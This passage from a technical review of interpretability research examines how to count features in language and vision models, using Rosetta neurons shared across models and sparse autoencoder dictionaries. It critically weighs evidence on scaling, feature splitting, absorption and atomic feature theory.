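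For vision models, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron was monosemantic. They gave it the 20 images that activated the neuron most, with heat maps of where the neuron fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the share among other neurons fell.

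Dravid and colleagues tested the judge by having it predict which of ten further images would activate a neuron. Five of the ten did, and the judge was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that its descriptions contain real information, but not that the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron can respond to one thing in its top 20 images and to several others at lower activations. The judge also called fewer neurons monosemantic when given more images, although the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore reasonably good, but the percentages of neurons judged monosemantic depend on the test.

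### A shift towards code and mathematics

In the larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, a greater proportion of Rosetta neurons responded most strongly to specialised text. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. They divided each category's share of these passages by its share of the text collection. Code made up 12 per cent of the collection, so if 24 per cent of the top passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

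The ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell in Pythia. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the larger models hadn't seen more code. The shift agrees with the probing results, in which more specialised concepts became concentrated in single neurons as models grew.

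The categories are narrow, though. "Mathematics" means one collection of automatically generated exercises (research papers in mathematics count as scientific text), and "code" means text from GitHub. Both collections are full of rigid, repetitive patterns, so the shift might partly reflect neurons that respond to formatting and symbols.

The researchers also tested how specialised a single neuron can be. They chose a Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B for which the passages that activated it most were JavaScript, and used it to find JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. For comparison, they did the same with a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript.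 They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| How they chose the training data | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
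| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Before this training, the perplexity was 6.73. The Rosetta neuron did almost as well as the true labels, which is strong evidence that this neuron is selective for JavaScript. But the test involved only one neuron of each kind in a single model. The researchers also picked the Rosetta neuron from all layers and the other neuron from only one, which somewhat favours the Rosetta neuron. The test also can't show whether such neurons become more common as models get larger.

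### Why the number might grow slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain both the power law and the polarization with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much the network gains from being able to read each one clearly, and assume that importance falls as a power law:

w_r = C · r^−β, with β greater than 1

where *r* is the rank. Each feature has an isolation score s_r. This is the variance the feature contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. If two models both give a feature a score of 3 and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the neurons' correlation is 0.75. Features with low scores lie in neurons that mix many features, and each network mixes them in its own way, so such neurons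 rarely match.

The network is assumed to choose the scores that maximise total benefit within a budget:

maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very noisy feature helps a lot, while cleaning up an already clean one helps little. It comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature, since the information in such a measurement grows as log(1 + s_r). The budget comes from assuming that the average variance per neuron has a fixed limit and that every neuron has some noise that never goes away.

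At the best allocation, a small extra amount of isolation must bring the same benefit for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some of the budget to the feature with the higher return would raise the total. The extra benefit for feature *r* is w_r/(1 + s_r). Setting this equal for all isolated features gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows as r₀^β. The total must equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature counts as a Rosetta neuron if its score reaches a threshold τ, which happens up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β). The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β), and since β is greater than 1, this is slower than N.

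With β = 2, τ = 3 and r₀ = 100, the 10th feature has a score of 10² − 1 = 99, the 50th has 2² − 1 = 3 and the 100th has 0, so the first 50 features count as Rosetta neurons. The scores add up to a budget of about 16,250 neurons. Doubling r₀ to 200 gives 100 Rosetta neurons but raises the budget to about 65,400, so the network needs about four times the neurons to double the count. The score of the 10th feature rises from 99 to 399. Most of the extra budget makes already clean features cleaner, which is the polarization effect.

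In the same example, the top feature has a score of 9,999, more than 60 per cent of the whole budget, so a single neuron would account for over 60 per cent of the variance of all neurons combined. The model permits this because it limits only the average variance, and it also assumes that extra cleanness always helps. These two assumptions matter most because the slow growth in the number of Rosetta neurons depends on them. If each neuron had its own limit, or if extra cleanness stopped helping above some level, the most important features would all use about the same amount of the budget, and the number of Rosetta neurons would grow in proportion to N.

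The exponent predicted by the neuron model also depends on β, which nobody has measured. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require β between about 1.4 and 2. In the quantization model, the fit to Pythia's losses implies that the use of quanta falls with exponent 1.083. If importance fell at that rate, the number of Rosetta neurons would grow with exponent 0.92, well above what Dravid and colleagues observed. This does not refute the neuron model, because importance in that model covers more than frequency of use, but the model accounts for the observed exponent only by fitting β to it.

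The researchers also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents. But they had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons, so the simulation tests whether matching detects isolated features, not whether the assumptions about benefit and budget hold.

### Rosetta neurons and the number of features

We can't infer from the power law how fast the number of features grows. Dravid and colleagues assume that a network always represents more features than it has neurons, but their derivation gives the same exponent if the number of features stays fixed, as long as the network can't isolate all of them. Under strong superposition, for example, a larger network could have more Rosetta neurons without representing any new features, because it gives more of the same features a nearly clean neuron.

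The count can also miss shared features or include some more than once. If two networks both represent a feature along a direction that involves hundreds of neurons, no single pair of neurons will reveal it, and researchers have to match latents from learned dictionaries instead. Duplicates can arise when both networks have several neurons for the same word, because these may form several matched pairs. The 2023 study grouped such duplicates into concepts, but the power law describes the number of neurons, including duplicates.

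We also don't know which Rosetta neurons are new at each size, because Dravid and colleagues only compared models of about the same size. If two large models share a neuron for JavaScript and two small models share a broader neuron for code, we can't tell whether the large models have the JavaScript neuron instead of the broader one or in addition to it.

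## Counting features with learned dictionaries

Counts of matching neurons leave out any feature spread over hundreds of neurons. Dictionary learning doesn't have this limitation because it looks for directions in activation space, so training a dictionary large enough to contain all of a model's features might be a way to count them. If adding latents no longer reduced the reconstruction error, that would suggest the dictionary was large enough.

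### How the error falls as a dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues measured this for GPT-4. Their TopK rule lets the researcher fix *k*, the number of latents active on each token, while varying the dictionary's size. With a sparsity penalty, that number can change with the dictionary's size, which makes it hard to tell whether a larger dictionary does better because it has more latents or because more of them are active at once.

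For a dictionary with *n* latents, of which *k* are active at a time, they fitted this formula:

error = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

An error of 1 is what one gets by always guessing the average activation, and 0 is a perfect reconstruction. The first term is a power law in *n*. The second term, the irreducible error, does not contain *n* at all, so it is the error that would remain however many latents one added. The formula gives these values:

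| Number of latents | Error with k = 32 | Error with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With k = 32, doubling the number of latents removes about 11 per cent of the reducible part of the error, and halving that part takes about 70 times as many latents. Each added latent reduces the error slightly less than the one before, and the curve has no sharp bend to mark where the dictionary has found every feature. We therefore can't use the error to decide when to stop counting.

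Some of the improvement would occur even if the extra latents corresponded to nothing in the model. Picking one latent out of a million takes 20 bits of information, and picking one out of 16 million takes 24, so a code of 32 latents from the larger dictionary can describe an activation in more detail. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes isn't quite fair.

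The irreducible error could come from unstructured noise in the activations, from structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture, or from *k* being too small, if more than 32 features are often active at once. The error does fall slightly when *k* rises. Its value is extrapolated from the dictionary sizes that were trained, and it describes a trend over realistic sizes, not a hard limit, because an infinitely large dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything.

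### Dead latents

The number of latents that a researcher asks for can be much larger than the number that ever fire. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 per cent | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35 per cent | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65 per cent | 12 million |

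The results for GPT-4 are evidence against reading the growing share of dead latents as a sign that Sonnet was running out of features. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die when they took no countermeasures, but they largely solved the problem with two changes to training. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder with rows and columns swapped, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. They also added a second objective that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that dead latents can come back into use. In their dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, only 7 per cent were dead.

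That leaves about 15 million live latents for GPT-4 and 12 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. These counts don't show which model has more features, because the two groups chose different dictionary sizes and trained the dictionaries differently. The choice of size also depends partly on the compute available. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grows as a power law in compute, somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. A laboratory with more compute should therefore train a larger dictionary and find more latents in the same model.

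### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They used k = 32 and a layer five sixths of the way through each model. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as latents were added, so the gap in the number of latents needed by small and large models widened at lower errors.

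This is the best-controlled comparison of model sizes using dictionaries, because the model family, relative depth and number of active latents were all held constant. The result is what we should expect if larger models represent more features, but two other explanations would also fit it.

A larger model might have more features active at once without having more features in total. Thirty-two latents would then cover a smaller part of each activation, so the error would be higher at every dictionary size.

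Larger models are usually wider, and noise is harder to reconstruct in a wider space. A fixed set of 32 perpendicular directions captures 3.2 per cent of the variance of random noise at width 1,000, but only 0.8 per cent at width 4,000. A dictionary can choose the best 32 latents for each activation, which raises both figures, but the figure at width 4,000 is still lower. If noise makes up the same proportion of the activations in both models, a dictionary with the same number of latents, and the same number active at once, will reconstruct the wider model's activations less accurately, even when both models have exactly the same features.

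The result is good evidence that activations become harder to describe with a few latents as models grow. It is weaker evidence about how many features models have, and it doesn't give a feature count for any model.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Researchers can also check a dictionary against a list of concepts the model is known to have. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the name of a concept and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

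Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the text. They compared the three dictionaries on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. For every dictionary there was a rough threshold frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent, and it was always slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

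The threshold is a little under one occurrence per million tokens with 1 million live latents, and a little under one per 12 million tokens with 12 million.

If a side street in London comes up once in a billion tokens, then by this rule a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including it. That is more than 80 times as many as Sonnet's largest dictionary had. If 7 per cent of latents die, the dictionary must start with about 1.1 billion. Each latent has one list of numbers in the encoder and one in the decoder, both as long as the model's width. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width, but at a width of 4,096 this dictionary would have about 9 trillion parameters.

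The amount of training text would also be a problem. If the street must appear 1,000 times for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, the dictionary needs a trillion tokens. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of text to grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, with an exponent of about 0.65. Going from 16 million latents to a billion would take 60 times as much text on the first estimate and 14 times as much on the second. Gao and colleagues point out that the second trend can't continue forever, because the amount of text per latent would eventually approach zero.

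A model can represent a concept that has no latent of its own in the dictionary, and the dictionary may still capture the information through a combination of other latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state are together enough to identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues can't tell whether the threshold depends on how often a concept occurred in Sonnet's training text or in the dictionary's, because the two were very similar.

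The three curves nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents. This is the most useful part of the result for counting, because if the largest dictionary had been close to exhausting Sonnet's features, its extra latents should not have captured rarer concepts. They did, so Sonnet probably has features for concepts that occur far less than once in 12 million tokens, at least in these four categories.

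The same test could help show the effect of model size. In a small model, the threshold might stop falling at a dictionary size that is feasible to train, while in a larger model it might keep falling. That difference would be much better evidence of an effect than a difference in the number of latents.

### The unexplained remainder

Interpretability researchers often call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of open dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested some of these on Wikipedia text and found less variance unexplained. At layer 6 of the 2-billion-parameter model, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents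 left 23 per cent unexplained with 38 latents active on average, and 19 per cent with 76 active.

These percentages can't be converted into a number of missing features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a billion and, when active, accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. It contributes one part in 10 billion of the total variance. A single percentage point of unexplained variance could therefore contain 100 million such features, or it could be noise and contain none. Even if a dictionary explained 99 per cent of the variance, the total number of features would still be almost completely unknown, and current dictionaries explain far less.

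The remainder is not all noise, because the model's predictions get worse without it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest dictionary, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. By another common measure, the dictionary preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. This measure is less informative because its zero point is a model with all activations at this layer set to zero, which predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

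Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a result that seems to point the other way. Their dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B left 24 per cent of the variance unexplained, but the model's loss was 0.20 lower with the reconstructions than with its own activations. Most dictionaries read a fixed layer, but theirs reads, for each token, the layer that most affects the score of a target token. The target was normally the correct next token, so the choice of layer could have leaked the answer, but the loss fell just as much when they used the model's own top guess instead.

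The gain was uneven, however: the loss fell by more than 0.4 on tokens where the model's top guess was right, but rose by about 0.15 where it was wrong. The reconstructions evidently make the model more confident in its original top guess. This result doesn't show that the missing variance is useless, because some of it may be information that keeps the model appropriately unsure.

### A count that rose with model size

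Zeng and colleagues also make the most direct recent claim about the number of features. They trained dictionaries on four models and counted what they call interpretable features, finding 433 in a model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 in one with 8 billion. They conclude that "larger models genuinely contain more decomposable factors".

Several of the settings changed along with the model:

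| Model | Width | Latents in the dictionary | k | Features counted | Share of latents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6 per cent |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43 per cent |

The number of latents in the dictionary was always eight times the model's width, so the 8-billion-parameter model's dictionary was 4.6 times as large as the smallest model's. If the share of latents that qualified had stayed at 6 per cent, the largest model would have had about 2,000 features. Dictionary size therefore explains a good part of the increase, but not the roughly sevenfold rise in the share of latents that qualified.

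The counting rule probably affected the comparison between model sizes. A latent counted if its activation exceeded 15 and it was active in at least four contexts among 10 million tokens. The cut-off of 15 was the same for every model, although the activation vectors were longer in wider models. Before training, Zeng and colleagues rescaled each activation vector so that its entries had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its squared length therefore equals the model's width, which is 896 in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. Each latent's direction has length 1, so a latent with activation 15 contributes a vector with a squared length of 15² = 225. That is 25 per cent of the total squared length in the smallest model and 5.5 per cent in the largest. If the latents are roughly perpendicular, at most 3 can pass the cut-off on any one token in the smallest model, compared with 18 in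 the largest.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Because *k* also grew with width, the larger models divide the total among more latents, and the average active latent is about equally strong in all four models. The effect on the count depends on how many latents are much stronger than average. Zeng and colleagues could measure this effect by repeating the count with a cut-off proportional to the length of the activation.

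The number of layers sampled also grew, from 9 in Llama-3.2-1B to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, because the method takes activations from a quarter to three quarters of the way through each model. More layers may well contain more kinds of features for the dictionary to learn.

The method also has a large effect on the count. On Llama-3.2-1B, with the same dictionary size and counting rule, an ordinary TopK dictionary yielded 2,916 features and the new method yielded 5,319, about 1.8 times as many. Between the two Llama models the count rose by a factor of 2.6, but the dictionary also doubled in size. The steepest part of the increase comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. These differences are too large to be random variation, since three random starts on Llama-3.2-1B gave counts within about 1 per cent of one another. Tripling the training text raised the count by only 5 per cent.

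Calling all the counted features "interpretable" also overstates the evidence, because the counts depend only on how strongly and how often a latent fires. GPT-4o rated a sample of 100 features per method for interpretability, but these ratings did not determine which features were counted.

Larger models may well have more features, but these counts are weak evidence for it. A better test, which would take little compute, would be to train dictionaries of 7,168 latents with k = 32 on all four models and see whether the count still rises with model size.

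### Dictionaries for whole families of models

Researchers no longer have to train their own dictionaries to compare model sizes, because several groups have published sets that cover most of a model family. The dictionary grows with the model in some of these sets but not in others.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. For ordinary (dense) models the number of latents is always 16 times the width. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which have many parameters for their width, and for these the team also trained dictionaries four times as large. Some examples:

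| Model | Parameters | Width | Latents per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 64,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 5,120 | 80,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 30 billion | 2,048 | 32,000 or 128,000 |

Almost none of these latents are dead by the end of training, so the number of live latents is close to the size of the dictionary. The three dense models have 32,000, 64,000 and 80,000 live latents, but this is not good evidence that the number of features grows steadily with model size. The fourth model has 18 times as many parameters as the first, yet it has either the same number of live latents or four times as many, depending on which dictionary is used. Adding up latents over all layers makes the apparent growth even steeper, because larger models have more layers. The total is about 0.9 million for the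 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and 5.2 million for the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, but a feature that persists through ten layers may be counted once in each.

*Qwen-Scope* also mixes two kinds of model. Its dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B come from an instruction-tuned version, and the others come from base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by using only instruction-tuned models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its dictionaries are also easier for other groups to reproduce because they were trained on a public text collection, while the Qwen Team used private data.

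*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is better suited to comparing sizes. It provides dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every model has the same set of dictionary sizes, about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, at each of four layers 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through. These dictionaries were trained to have about 10, 50 or 150 latents active at a time. Activations were rescaled to the same average squared length only during training, and the released dictionaries take the model's raw activations. Anyone who counts latents above some strength must therefore still set the cut-off relative to the length of each model's activations.

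This design uses the same number of latents for the smallest and largest models, so comparing that number is uninformative. Researchers can instead compare how much variance a dictionary of a given size leaves unexplained in each model, and which concepts from a fixed list the dictionary contains. Comparing unexplained variance would extend the GPT-4 result to a model family that anyone can study.

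### What to hold fixed

The number of live latents measures how many directions a particular training procedure produced for reconstructing activations, given the dictionary size, text, sparsity and budget. The count can't exceed the dictionary size, and with good training it has come close to that limit for every model tried. The count is also not a reliable lower bound on the number of features, because a large dictionary may split one feature among several latents.

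A fair comparison between model sizes would keep these things the same:

- the family of models and their training text, so that a larger model hasn't simply seen more;
- the dictionary size, or better a whole range of sizes for each model;
- the method, including whatever keeps latents from dying;
- the text used to train the dictionary, and how much of it;
- the relative depth of the layer, and the number of layers if there are several;
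- the rule for counting a latent, with any cut-off set relative to the length of the activations.

A careful comparison between model sizes would train each dictionary several times. Many latents depend on the random initialization, so one that appears only in the larger model's dictionary might be missing from the smaller model's by chance.

The hardest choice is the number of active latents, *k*. Gao and colleagues kept *k* at 32 for all models, which puts a larger model at a disadvantage if it has more features active at once. Zeng and colleagues raised *k* in step with width, which gives the larger model's latents more opportunities to fire whether or not it has more features active. Because either choice can bias the comparison, it should be repeated at several values of *k*. If a difference between a small and a large model appears at only one value, it probably reflects the dictionary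 rather than the models.

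## Whether larger dictionaries find new features or divide old ones

When researchers train dictionaries of different sizes on the same model, the model's features stay fixed, so any difference between the latents comes from the dictionaries. The extra latents in a larger dictionary could capture features that the smaller one missed or divide features that it had already captured.

### Splitting and absorption

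In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent as a dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

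To see why this happens, suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction *p*, "starts with SH" along *c₁* and "starts with ST" along *c₂*. All three directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. The activation is p + c₁ for "ship" and p + c₂ for "stone", and these two kinds of word are equally common. The best dictionary depends on how many latents it can use:

- With one latent, the best direction is the average of the two activations. The latent fires on every S word, and the squared error is 0.5 because the dictionary can't tell "ship" from "stone".
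- With two latents, one can point along p + c₁ and the other along p + c₂. The error falls to zero, but no latent fires on all S words.
- With three latents, the dictionary can have *p*, *c₁* and *c₂* separately. The error is also zero, and the broad latent is back.

A sparsity penalty favours the pair of combined latents even when the dictionary has room for a third latent. The pair reconstructs "ship" with one latent at strength 1.41 (the square root of 2), while the separate latents need two at strength 1, for a total of 2. The model represents "starts with S" the same way throughout, so the broad latent can disappear without any change in the model.

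In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for S words and another for the single word "short". If the second latent's direction already includes *p*, the part shared by all S words, the first doesn't need to fire on "short". This can happen if the first latent's encoder direction is *p* − *c*, where *c* is the part specific to "short". The dot product with this direction is 1 for an S word without *c* and 0 for "short". Reconstruction is as good as before, with one fewer active latent. If narrow latents cover a fifth of all S words in this way, the broad latent has a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of at most 0.89, even if the model represents the first letter perfectly.

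In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for feature splitting and absorption in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, using sparse probes to read first letters from the latents. They counted a split when adding one more latent to the probe raised its F1 by more than a set threshold. Adding a second latent raised F1 sharply for the letter L but hardly changed it for N. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in sparser or larger ones. A larger dictionary can therefore detect a broad concept less well than a smaller one.

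### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues devised a test, called stitching, for whether a latent in a larger dictionary carries new information. They add the latent to a smaller dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. The error falls if the smaller dictionary lacked the information, and rises if the latent duplicates information already there. For example, if a dictionary correctly reconstructs a feature at strength 2, adding a duplicate latent raises the reconstructed strength to 4 and the squared error from 0 to 4.

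"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper sorted them by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions of length 1. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. When latents were added one at a time to the smallest dictionary, novel latents mostly reduced the error and reconstruction latents tended to increase it. The cut-off came from exploratory analysis, and for Gemma it was 0.4.

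The second-smallest dictionary had 768 more latents than the smallest, and 657 of its 1,536 latents were novel by comparison, so most of the extra capacity seems to have gone to new directions. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was evidently missing something about these inputs, because its error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary.

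Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for the latents they resembled. They added the novel latents first and then swapped in the others, turning the 768-latent dictionary step by step into the 12,288-latent one. Adding novel latents increased the number of latents active on each token, and swapping reduced it. Both steps lowered the error on average.

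Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which splitting alone does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent a blue square with two latents, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, can represent it with one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has combined the features instead of dividing them.

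*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports one case in which a larger dictionary seems to have found a new feature. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the middle of the model, the larger dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the smaller one was for historical movements in general. They conclude that larger dictionaries learn new features and not just combinations of existing ones. But this is only one example, which could equally be "historical movements" splitting into narrower topics. Stitching the Brexit latent into the smaller dictionary would show whether it adds information.

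### The case against canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). The novel latents show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the latents of larger dictionaries are atomic, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the latents of the first.

This "meta-SAE" was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a dictionary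 about the same size as the meta-SAE that was trained directly on GPT-2.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions, so much of the average latent is not a sum of the parts it found. The Einstein latent could also be a case of absorption. If the model has one feature for Einstein and another for scientists, a sparse dictionary may well include some of the "scientist" direction in the Einstein latent because the two usually occur together. The latent would then be composite even though the model's own features were not.

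### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a fixed set of features. They start from a postulate that makes the linear representation hypothesis precise. Under this postulate, there are *M* features, their strengths are never negative, and at most *K* of them are active in any text. The features' directions must also differ enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same representation.

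They prove that such a description is close to unique. Any other dictionary that describes every representation exactly must either have at least as many latents as there are features or, for some representations, use at least twice as many active latents. No dictionary of any size can describe every representation exactly with fewer than *K* active latents.

The theorem assumes that every set of *K* features occurs together, at strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes don't meet this assumption, so they don't contradict the theorem, even though nine combined latents can describe each shape with one active latent and six separate latents need two. If blue and square always have strength 1, one combined latent describes a blue square perfectly. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the combined direction leaves a squared error of 0.5. Whether a dictionary should combine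 features therefore depends on how much their strengths vary in the model and its data. The theorem's assumption can't hold strictly for language, because some features exclude each other, such as a word starting with A and the same word starting with S.

Real dictionaries are too small to contain every feature and only approximate the activations. The theory's "recovery principle" deals with this case. It holds that a dictionary with *m* latents, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal error recovers the most common features in its training text. It guarantees recovery of feature *i* if

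pᵢ ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where pᵢ is the share of texts that contain feature *i*, features are ranked from most to least common, and *C* is a constant. This condition requires the feature to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. The second theorem allows features to exclude each other, but it does assume that no feature always accompanies another. A third theorem covers broad features that are always active when a narrower one is.

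The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many features. Peng and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on simulated data recover many more features than the guarantee covers. The theory predicts that dictionaries of different sizes will share features, but not how many.

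### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, usually to search for texts with similar meanings. The dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 latents, and the number of latents active on each text, *k*, rose with dictionary size from 32 to 128.

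The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. The researchers counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the latents for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary. When the researchers compared the latents' activations instead, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

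The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share latents. The researchers compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched, depending on the pair of collections. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and usually only about 1 per cent did.

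The third prediction is that a large enough dictionary should contain both broad and narrow features, even if the broad ones are missing at intermediate sizes. This mostly held for three sets of nested categories (word beginnings, places and biological species), where average scores were highest at the two largest sizes. For inputs that begin with the letter A, the broad latent disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of inputs of each kind on which a latent fired in the Gemini dictionaries:

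| Dictionary size | Latent | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Broad "a" | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | Closest to broad "a" | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 131,072 | Broad "a" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that mix several atomic features. The smallest dictionary has one latent that is mostly the broad feature. The middle one has latents that each mix the broad feature with a narrow one, like the pair of combined latents in the "ship" and "stone" example. The largest has room to keep the broad and narrow features separate. The largest dictionary for the Gemini model also has many other nested latents, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

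But the broad latent did not disappear when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same *k* as the largest ones. Its earlier disappearance was therefore mainly due to too few active latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right sparsity, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If a broad latent fails to return, one can always say that *k* was too low, because nobody knows the true value of *K*.

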